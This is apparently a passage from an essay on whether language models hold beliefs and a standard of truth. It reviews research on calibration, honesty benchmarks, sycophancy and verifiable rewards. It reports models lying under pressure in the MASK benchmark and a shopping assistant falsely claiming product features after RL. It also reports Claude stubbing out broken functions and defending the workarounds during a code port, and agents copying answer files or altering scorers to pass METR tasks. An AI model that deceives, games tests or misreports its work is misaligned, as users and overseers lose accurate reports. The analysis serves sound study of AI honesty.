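−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

If 70% of writers give a certain answer and a network assigns that answer probability p, the network's average log loss is 0.76 when p is 0.9 and reaches its minimum, 0.61, when p is 0.7. So a network that predicts text well will be calibrated about what people write. It will also be fairly well calibrated about the truth on questions from textbooks and quizzes, where the answer people write is usually right. It might not be on whether Pluto is a planet, because many older texts say that it is.

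The probability a model gives to an answer can also understate its confidence. BOT could be sure which country lies to the south of Rwanda and still give "Burundi" a modest probability, because its reply might equally well begin with "The" or "That would be". In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic addressed this by having a model write an answer, then showing it the question and that answer and asking whether the answer was true or false. They took the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence. Large models did fairly well at this, and did better when they were first shown several other answers they had generated. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer, but this ability carried over only partly to new kinds of question.

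Passing this self-evaluation by repeating what people write is harder, because nobody has published a list of this model's mistakes. But the model could treat its answer as a pupil's and estimate whether a teacher would mark it right. It would need information about which answers are true to do that well, so a pass, like an accurate probe, suggests that the model tracks truth.

Later results are less encouraging. When Luo and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B whether its own answers were true, it did barely better than guessing. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies, mostly from 2025, in which both token probabilities and the confidence that models express in words were often poorly calibrated.

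Psychologists have repeatedly found that people are overconfident about hard general-knowledge questions. Weather forecasters are much better calibrated, probably because they find out the next day whether they were right. We don't conclude that overconfident people have no beliefs, and a badly calibrated model could have beliefs too. Good calibration wouldn't show that a model has beliefs, because the model might only be good at predicting answer keys.

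### Facts that stand alone

Another way to measure confidence is to ask a model the same question many times and count how often it gives the same answer. Xu and colleagues found 995 questions that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, accuracy on these questions fell to 33.8%.

One question was which Brazilian served as Vice-President of the International Mathematical Union in 2012. On its own, the model always correctly answered Marcelo Viana. After reading that six other AI agents had answered "Jacob Palis", it switched to Palis.

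Xu and colleagues think that answers like this are brittle because the model has memorized one fact without much around it. They therefore ask about related facts as well, such as other parts of Viana's career, and combine the results into a score:

score = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Here p is how often the model gets the original question right, and p₁ to pₘ are how often it gets each of the m related questions right. If it always gets the original right, and gets two related questions right 90% and 40% of the time, the score is 1 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. If it gets both related questions right 90% of the time, the score is 0.9. The measure is severe because these rates are multiplied, so the score is zero if there is even one related question the model never gets right.

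The researchers took 2,000 questions from existing collections, matched each with nearly eight related facts on average, and tested four models. Among the questions that a model always answered correctly at first, the answers to those with high scores held up better. When other agents misled Qwen2.5, for example, its accuracy fell by 16% on roughly the third of questions with the highest scores and by 26% on roughly the third with the lowest. In a version of Qwen3 trained to reason at length, the drops were 11% and 23%. Asking the models to reconsider their answer in a second turn helped in nearly every case, but asking them to reason step by step before answering sometimes made things worse.

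A model that changes its answer after six other agents disagree could be reasoning well, if it takes those agents to be competent. Suppose it is 95% sure that the answer is Viana and not Palis, which is odds of 19 to 1. If each agent independently picks the right name 60% of the time, six votes for Palis multiply the odds by (0.4/0.6)⁶, or about 0.088. The new odds are about 1.7 to 1, and the model should still say Viana, with 63% confidence. But if each agent is right 70% of the time, the same six votes should reduce its confidence in Viana to 11%. If the agents are copies of one model, their votes are far from independent and should count for much less.

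Mistakes are harder to excuse with Xu and colleagues' other kind of context, which contains only true statements about the wrong person. If the right answer were Newton, the model might read several facts about Leibniz that have no bearing on the question. Accuracy fell here too, most of all for answers with low scores. Predicting text could easily produce this mistake, because a page that keeps mentioning Leibniz is likely to mention him again.

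Even the better results are compatible with imitation. A model that has read a great deal about Viana tends to answer related questions correctly and to associate his name more strongly with the post. The connection between the score and firmness might come from that exposure. But a person's belief about Viana probably gets its firmness from much the same source. The training experiment by Xu and colleagues helps a little. They taught Qwen2.5 100 facts it had got wrong, then trained it to keep giving the same answers when various contexts preceded the question. Under misleading context, its average accuracy on those facts was 60.6%, compared with 33.4% for the best standard method. The training made the model more resistant, but resisting context in general is different from recognizing which context is misleading.

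This test was inspired by Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which participants had to say which of three lines matched another in length after several actors had given the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the actors about a third of the time, even though they could see the lines. They did so much less often when one actor gave the right answer, and one right answer among the wrong ones had a similar effect on the models. Xu and colleagues haven't compared their score with human judgments of whether somebody understands a fact.

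### Saying one thing under pressure and another without it

Many of Asch's participants gave answers they didn't believe. To find out whether models do this, researchers need a measure of what a model believes that doesn't depend on what it says under pressure. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) question the model both with and without pressure, and treat what it says without pressure as its belief.

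Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. The researchers put the model in a situation where a false statement would be convenient, such as writing a press release for an organization that would like the figure to be lower. Separately, they ask the model about the fact three times in a neutral way, adding two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. A second model works out what the statement made under pressure says about the same fact. The researchers count that statement as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief, but not if the model avoided the subject or had no consistent belief.

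This separates honesty from accuracy. If a model always says in neutral conditions that the poverty rate was 9%, and repeats that figure in the press release, it is honest even though the figure is wrong.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models that were current in early 2025. In the ten for which they list rates, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate, and their neutral answers were more often consistent, but they were not more honest. If anything they lied more. (The correlation between computing power and honesty was −0.6 across 27 models.)

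They also asked GPT-4o about its earlier statements after removing the pressure, for instance by telling it to step out of its role. Its answers about whether it had lied matched the benchmark's classification in 83.6% of the clear cases. It could have worked this out just by rereading the press release, but it did apply a standard of truth to something it had written when asked.

A defender of the role-play account would say that the neutral questions bring out the usual assistant, the pressure brings out a press officer, and the two characters give different answers. Ren and colleagues left out obvious fiction, but their follow-up question worked by taking the model out of its role, which gives this reading some support. They also build the intention to deceive into the situation instead of checking that the model has it. So S and B might differ even if neither the model nor the character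 it plays has lied.

Whether the model has a belief depends less on whether that counts as lying than on whether B is stable. A press officer who knows the real figure and prints another one has a belief, and she couldn't be lying without it. If a model printed whatever suited the occasion and had no consistent answer otherwise, we would have much less reason to say it had a belief. MASK puts those cases in a separate category, and larger models fall into it less often.

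Passing MASK is less informative. A model might pass because its developers trained it to refuse dubious requests, or because it gives the most common answer about the poverty rate whatever the situation. Many people would fail, since some people's jobs include writing misleading press releases. Their failure would give us reason to doubt their honesty, but it would be implausible to conclude that they believe nothing.

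### An index of indifference

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned Frankfurt's notion of indifference to truth into a number. For each of many statements they measure the model's belief p, between 0 and 1, and record its claim y, which is 1 if it says the statement is true and 0 if it says it is false. The index is

BI = 1 − |r|, where r = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ × √(q(1 − q))

In this formula, μ₁ is the average belief in the statements the model claims are true, μ₀ is the average belief in those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and q is the share of statements it claims are true. So r is the correlation between belief and claim.

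Suppose a model's beliefs about four statements are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, which have a standard deviation of 0.354. If it labels the first two true and the others false, μ₁ is 0.85, μ₀ is 0.15 and r is (0.7 / 0.354) × 0.5 = 0.99, so the index is 0.01. A model that consistently lies would label the first two false and the others true. Its r would be −0.99, but its index would also be 0.01, because its answers depend on its beliefs as closely as an honest model's do. If the model labels the first and third true and the others false, r drops to 0.14 and the index is 0.86.

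Liang and colleagues used a simulated shop to compare Llama-3-8b before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. A user wants a certain feature in a product, such as 8K resolution. The assistant may have information that the cheapest item has the feature, information that it doesn't, or no information either way.

Before this training, the model claimed that the item had the feature in 20.9% of the cases where it had no information and in 11.8% of those where it knew the feature was missing. Afterwards, these rates rose to 84.5% and 67.9%. The statistical association between the facts the model was given and its claims fell by about half. According to Liang and colleagues, the model became less committed to reporting its beliefs, though the beliefs themselves remained nearly as accurate. They conclude that this kind of training makes models more indifferent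 to the truth.

Hofweber and colleagues suggested that human feedback could give a model's internal states the function of being true, if raters reward truthfulness. In the simulated shop, training rewarded the model for pleasing the customer, which weakened the connection between its beliefs and its claims. Different feedback might strengthen that connection, for example if a company checked whether customers got the product they were promised and rewarded the model when they did.

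If a model claims that everything is true, there are no statements from which to calculate μ₀, and the index is undefined. The index therefore can't score a model that is about as indifferent to the truth as possible. This matters here because the trained model was moving toward claiming that everything is true.

There is also some doubt about whether p is the model's belief. Liang and colleagues obtain it from the probability the model gives to the first token of its answer to a multiple-choice question. That answer is another output in a different format, so the index measures how well two kinds of output agree. A model that had only learned from text which answer goes with which question would tend to give the same answer in both formats, so a low index would be unsurprising. A high index is more revealing, because it shows that the model still produces the better answer in one setting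 while something else determines what it tells the customer. People's scores would surely depend on the setting too. Bob's index would be low when he gives Alice directions, and perhaps much higher when he is selling her his car.

### Talking a model out of two plus two

Some beliefs are supposed to be nearly immune to pressure. If a stranger tells Bob that 2 + 2 = 5, Bob won't reconsider, even if he can't answer all the arguments. Wittgenstein compared such certainties to the hinges on which a door turns, because people's doubts and inquiries depend on holding them fixed.

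Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, looked for something similar in language models. They chose five propositions: 2 + 2 = 4, the Earth is round, evolution is true, people landed on the Moon, and Madrid is the capital of Spain. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026. Each conversation began with a false alternative to one of the propositions, which the model rejected. The researchers then tried to change the model's answer without offering evidence about the proposition itself, adapting each move to the model's last reply.

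In one conversation, the researchers got the model to agree that it and the user were friends and that friends trust each other, and then insisted that Barcelona was the capital of Spain. Some models, including versions of Gemini and DeepSeek, accepted it. The researchers also used a philosophical argument. They pressed a model to admit that its convictions were only statistical products of its training data, and argued that it therefore couldn't be sure about the Moon landings. GPT-4o eventually called the user's denial of the landings "reasonable". Under similar arguments about sources that a model can't check for itself, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet eventually wrote that the Earth is flat.

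The newer models held out longer and resisted some moves that had worked on the older ones, but Sokol and colleagues still found conversations in which the models gave way. The researchers take this as evidence that the five propositions are not core beliefs for these models, at least under the conditions of the test. They don't claim that the models have no core beliefs.

The evidence is weaker than it might seem. A search that adapts to every reply and stops when it succeeds can show that a model can be made to give way, but not how often it would do so in an ordinary conversation. Sokol and colleagues also count a model as giving way if it openly suspends judgment. A philosophy student who can't refute a sceptic might suspend judgment about whether she has hands while still acting as if she does.

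The sceptical argument relies on the claim that the listener's sentences are statistical products without any access to the world. Applied to a language model, this is close to what Shanahan argued in 2022, and many philosophers accept some version of it. Bob can reject it as a description of himself, but a model that has learned to be modest about its own nature may have no good reply. If the model accepts the premise, withdrawing its claim about the Moon may be consistent. It has much less excuse for going on to write that the Earth is flat, because an argument that nobody can be sure is no reason to believe the opposite.

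Researchers could test how deep such a concession goes by continuing the conversation. After a model has agreed that 2 + 2 = 5, they could ask it to add up a restaurant bill or work out how many chairs two couples need. If it still answers four chairs, the concession has changed little beyond what it says about arithmetic. If it answers five, the concession has affected how it reasons. Either result seems possible, given how unevenly Lampinen and colleagues' conversation about chakras affected what the model represented as true.

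Most people would pass Sokol and colleagues' test, though partly for bad reasons. Sokol and colleagues point out that people rationalize to protect their core beliefs, even when they can see that the evidence is against them. A program that could only print "2 + 2 = 4" would never give way either. A model could also pass by imitation, because its training text contains a vast number of statements that 2 + 2 = 4 and many patient replies to people who think the Earth is flat.

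A test for a standard of truth would therefore have to combine pressure with evidence. Firmness alone is not enough, since Slocum and colleagues' models firmly defended implanted falsehoods against Claude's objections. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (2026) points out that some of the information a model receives in a long interaction should change its beliefs and some should not. For instance, a model with old training data might say that the capital of Burundi is Bujumbura. It should keep that answer if a user says that friends ought to agree, or that six other people think it is Kigali. It should change its answer if the user shows it the government's announcement that the political capital is moving to Gitega. It should be more hesitant if the announcement turns out to come from a website that also says the Earth is flat.

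## Systems that check their claims against the world

A system that can search the web can find the announcement about Gitega without a user showing it, compare it with pages that contradict it and change its answer. Shanahan's 2022 case against the bare model rested partly on its inability to do anything like this, and the bare model still can't. But he added that outside criteria of truth, such as agreement with other speakers, only make sense for a whole system. Many systems now have some of these criteria.

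### Search, cameras and robots

Search mainly lets a system compare its answer with what people have said. A web page that places Burundi south of Rwanda contains somebody's statement, and if ten websites copy from one another, their agreement provides little more evidence than one page would. Bob also relies on other people's statements when he looks it up, though, and most people who know where Burundi is have never been there.

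A photograph is evidence that nobody had to put into words, but a system that gets a single photograph from a user can't take another look at the scene. If it says "dog", it can't find out whether it was responding to the dog or to the kennel, a concern Shanahan raised about images. A robot could walk round the kennel and look again. It could also go to the pot in Shanahan's example and report whether there was water in it. Someone could test whether the report came from looking by telling the robot that the pot was full and then emptying it.

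Shanahan requires a system to have a general ability to update its beliefs in the light of evidence, but not to check every claim. Alice has that ability even when she answers from memory, so a system that could search but answers without searching might also qualify. It is less clear how broad the ability has to be. An agent that can only run code can revise its claims about its programs, but that gives us little reason to credit it with a belief about Burundi.

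### A claim tested and revised

Code is the easiest case to follow, because the agent can find out in seconds whether a program gives the right result. Suppose Alice asks a coding agent for a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. The agent writes one that returns "yes" whenever the year is divisible by 4, and states that the function is correct.

The agent then runs the project's tests. One fails on the year 1900, which is divisible by 4 but was not a leap year. The loop around the model adds a line to the model's input with the expected answer, "no", and the function's answer, "yes". The network's weights haven't changed, but the text it continues now includes the failure. The agent writes that its claim was wrong, because years ending in 00 are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. It corrects the function, and the tests pass. Later it opens another file, where it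 had used the same faulty rule to count the days between two dates, and corrects the rule there too, although no test covers that file.

The last step is the most informative, because the agent could have made the test pass just by adding a line that answers "no" for 1900. It might have sent Alice the same message, that it had found and fixed the mistake. But the function would still be wrong about 2100, and the count of days in the other file would still be wrong too. If an agent corrects the rule everywhere it used it, it is treating the falsehood as an error and not just getting rid of a failed test. Correcting the rule everywhere is also a fuller example of system-detectable error than repairing one function.

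### Porting Bun to Rust

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes what is probably the largest documented case of this kind. Bun is a set of tools for running JavaScript programs. In May 2026, copies of Claude translated its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so his account isn't independent. Willison (2026) confirmed one part of it by finding the number of an unreleased version of Bun in his own copy of Anthropic's coding program.

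Once the files were translated and sorted into separate packages, the Rust compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, reported about 16,000 errors. Sumner's workflow divided them among 64 copies of Claude. One copy fixed a batch of errors, two others looked for faults in the fixes, and another applied their corrections. The tests came next, and two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Eventually the whole suite passed on all six platforms. Claude had repeated the process from the leap-year example many thousands of times, mostly without a person pointing out individual mistakes.

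But early on, Claude responded to the instruction to get everything to compile by replacing the functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, which compile but do nothing. It also wrote long comments defending its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem went away within a few hours.

The comments are intriguing because a system that defends a workaround seems to represent it as needing a defence. But human programmers write such comments too, so Claude might have produced the excuse because excuses usually accompany workarounds, much as "little star" follows "Twinkle, twinkle".

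A better sign is that one of the reviewing copies found a fault in code that had compiled. The code passed memory to a library that would release it, but Rust would already have released it by then. The reviewer saw only the changed code, not the first copy's reasoning, and worked out what would go wrong. It had been instructed to assume that the code was faulty, but that alone wouldn't have told it where the fault was.

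The port passed every test, but Sumner lists 19 things that had worked in the old version and broke in the new one. In one case, the translation had left a number in the code with a comment marking it as a stand-in until a later phase. The number cut the limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects hit the lower limit. No test had failed because of the number, even though the comment showed in plain English that it still needed correcting.

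### Proofs that a computer can check

A mathematical proof can read well and still be wrong. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, models such as GPT-5.2 Pro confidently produced proofs for all ten, and experts found two correct. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

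A computer can also review a proof if it is written in Lean, a programming language for proofs. The computer accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules. If a language model proposes proofs and Lean checks them, we can trust an accepted proof however the model came up with it. Shanahan anticipated something like this in 2022. He thought we can trust a theorem prover because its steps preserve truth by design, and suggested building a language model into a system with the same property.

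On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction on which the other two depended. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Infobae reports that experts, rather than the model, found the sign error.

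Lean checks that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but not that the statement means the same as the English one. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the motion of fluids always have well-behaved solutions. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge, compares OpenAI's paper with the Lean code and finds that they differ. In one lemma, the Lean version assumes control over one more derivative than the paper does to reach the same conclusion. It is as if the paper claimed something about all even numbers and the Lean code proved it only for multiples of 4. The Lean proof could therefore be valid while the paper's claim remained unproved.

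According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. It is also possible that the model had to add an assumption to get the proof through Lean and never corrected the paper. It would then resemble an agent that fixes the leap-year rule in the file with tests and leaves it wrong in the other file. Either way, someone had to read both versions to notice the difference.

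### Correctness as a reward

Checks of this kind can also shape a model during training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, developers give a model a problem for which a program can check the answer, such as a sum or a coding task with tests. The model writes several answers, and the program scores each one 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. In a common version of the method, the training program then compares each score with the group's average:

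advantage = score − average score

If one of four answers is correct, the average reward is 0.25, so the correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each of the others has −0.25. The training program adjusts the weights to make the correct answer's tokens more likely and the other answers' tokens less likely. If all four answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

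OpenAI used an earlier, related method for formal mathematics. Its model searched for proofs, and the developers retrained it on those that a proof checker accepted. Automatic checking matters because people take so long to grade long proofs. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, the mathematician Terence Tao said in June 2025 that nobody could hire enough humans to grade them.

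Shanahan describes fine-tuning as a slight skew towards what raters approve of, which doesn't quite fit this kind of training. A proof checker accepts any valid proof, even of a theorem that every mathematician believes to be false. So Hofweber and colleagues' doubt about raters, who can reward only what they believe, doesn't apply to it. On Hofweber and colleagues' account, a model trained this way could have some internal states whose function is to be true, at least about sums and programs.

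However, the reward usually depends only on the final answer. A model that gets the right number through two mistakes that cancel out gets the same reward as one that reasons correctly. For most questions about the world, the program can only compare the model's answer with one that a person wrote. If the answer key wrongly puts Burundi north of Rwanda, training will reward the model for repeating the error.

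### Points for guessing

A score can also reward something other than truth when every answer in the key is right. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and three co-authors argue that models bluff partly because common tests reward them for it. Most such tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has probability p of being right, then its expected scores are

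guessing: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

abstaining: 0

So guessing is better whenever the guess has any chance of being right. A model with no information about a stranger's birthday can name any date and score 1/365 of a point on average. Over thousands of questions, a model that always guesses will outscore one with the same knowledge that answers "I don't know" when it doesn't know.

Kalai and his co-authors propose that tests deduct points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the instructions. Suppose the model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident. A right answer then earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and "I don't know" scores 0. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − 3(1 − p). This is 0.2 when p = 0.8, so the model should answer. It is −0.6 when p = 0.6 and about −2.99 for a random guess at a birthday (p = 1/365),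 so in both cases the model should say that it doesn't know.

The usual scoring rule gives a false answer the same score as no answer, so a model needs only to find its most probable answer. The other rule scores a false answer below no answer, which means the model also has to estimate how likely its answer is to be true. This second rule is closer to a standard of truth, although a model could learn to abstain in the right places only because doing so improves its score.

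In July 2025, an OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and gave no answer to the last one. Scientific American, which spoke with two members of the team about this, described the missing answer as a major step against hallucination. A blank and a worthless attempt both get zero at the Olympiad, so the model gained no points by leaving the problem blank. But this was only one problem, and a model that had run out of time would also have given no answer.

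### Passing without being right

Some agents get points by cheating, which can mean copying the expected answers from a file or changing the program that does the scoring. METR, an organization that measures what AI agents can do, encountered this problem when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In METR's June 2026 report, the estimate depended heavily on how METR counted cheating, and METR didn't consider the figures robust.

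For example, suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person eight hours. The scoring program passes six of its attempts, but the model cheated on two of those. If the two count as successes, the model's success rate is 60% and its horizon is longer than eight hours. If they count as failures, the rate is 40% and the horizon is shorter. If METR left them out, the rate would be four out of eight, or 50%.

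An agent that cheats on a programming test may still have a notion of truth, since cheating can take a good deal of knowledge. If an agent looks for the answer file only after its own program has failed, something in the system has registered that the program doesn't work. If it then tells the user that the program works, it resembles a press officer who knows the real poverty rate and publishes a different one. But an agent might also copy the answers straight away because that is the quickest way to pass, without representing its program as right or wrong at all. Researchers could look at when an agent cheats, and whether it admits to it when asked, to tell these cases apart.

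One of the Bun project's tests fed Bun a file with tables nested 25,000 deep and required it to report an error instead of crashing. The Rust version needed less memory for each level, so it read the whole file, and the test failed even though nothing was wrong with the new program. An agent that cared only about passing could have made Bun reject the file anyway, while an agent with truth as its standard should report that the program works and the test is out of date. One case like this is better evidence of an agent's standard than many ordinary repairs, because in an ordinary repair both agents would do the same thing.

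### Whose standard it is

Much of the standard in the Bun project came from outside the model. The existing test suite largely determined what counted as working. Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions when he saw the workarounds, and he checked that the tests were actually running. Otherwise, Claude might have kept stubbing out functions.

People also learn their standards from others. Bob learned from a teacher what counts as a correct sum, but the standard becomes his own when he can apply it to sums no teacher will mark, and can tell the teacher that the answer in the back of the book is wrong. By that measure, the reviewing copy that found the memory fault had some of the standard, since it wasn't responding to a failed test. The agent that replaced broken functions with empty ones had much less of it. Both were Claude, working with different instructions and different text, so it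 is hard to attribute the standard to the model alone.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which accompanied an earlier release in August 2026, credits the mathematical arguments to the model, while the company's staff take responsibility for their correctness. If asserting something means that others can hold you to it, the staff made the assertions. The model may still have believed what it wrote, just as a student may believe a thesis that a supervisor vouches for.

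Outsiders also can't easily tell how much of the checking the model did. OpenAI told journalists that nearly every manuscript came from one prompt to one agent. If so, little outside the model could have corrected it while it worked. But the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, thinks people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate its results.

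OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published results in 372 groups, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Sutherland wants the company to publish the failures as well. They would reveal more than the solved problems, because the published manuscripts could look the same whether or not the model recognized when it had failed. It may usually have recognized and reported its failures, which would be good evidence that it can tell a proof from something that only looks like one. Or it may have written a confident proof every time, as the models did on First Proof, and Lean or the staff rejected the bad ones.

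Watching coding agents in ordinary use can't settle whether their standard is the truth or the tests, because nobody knows which tests are wrong. Researchers could plant wrong tests by giving an agent a project in which five of the hundred tests pass only if the code returns a false result, such as that 1900 was a leap year. They would offer the agent no reward for objecting. If it made all hundred pass without comment, its standard would be the tests. If it refused the five and explained why, they could swap in a different model and keep the rest of the system the same, to see whether the objections stopped.
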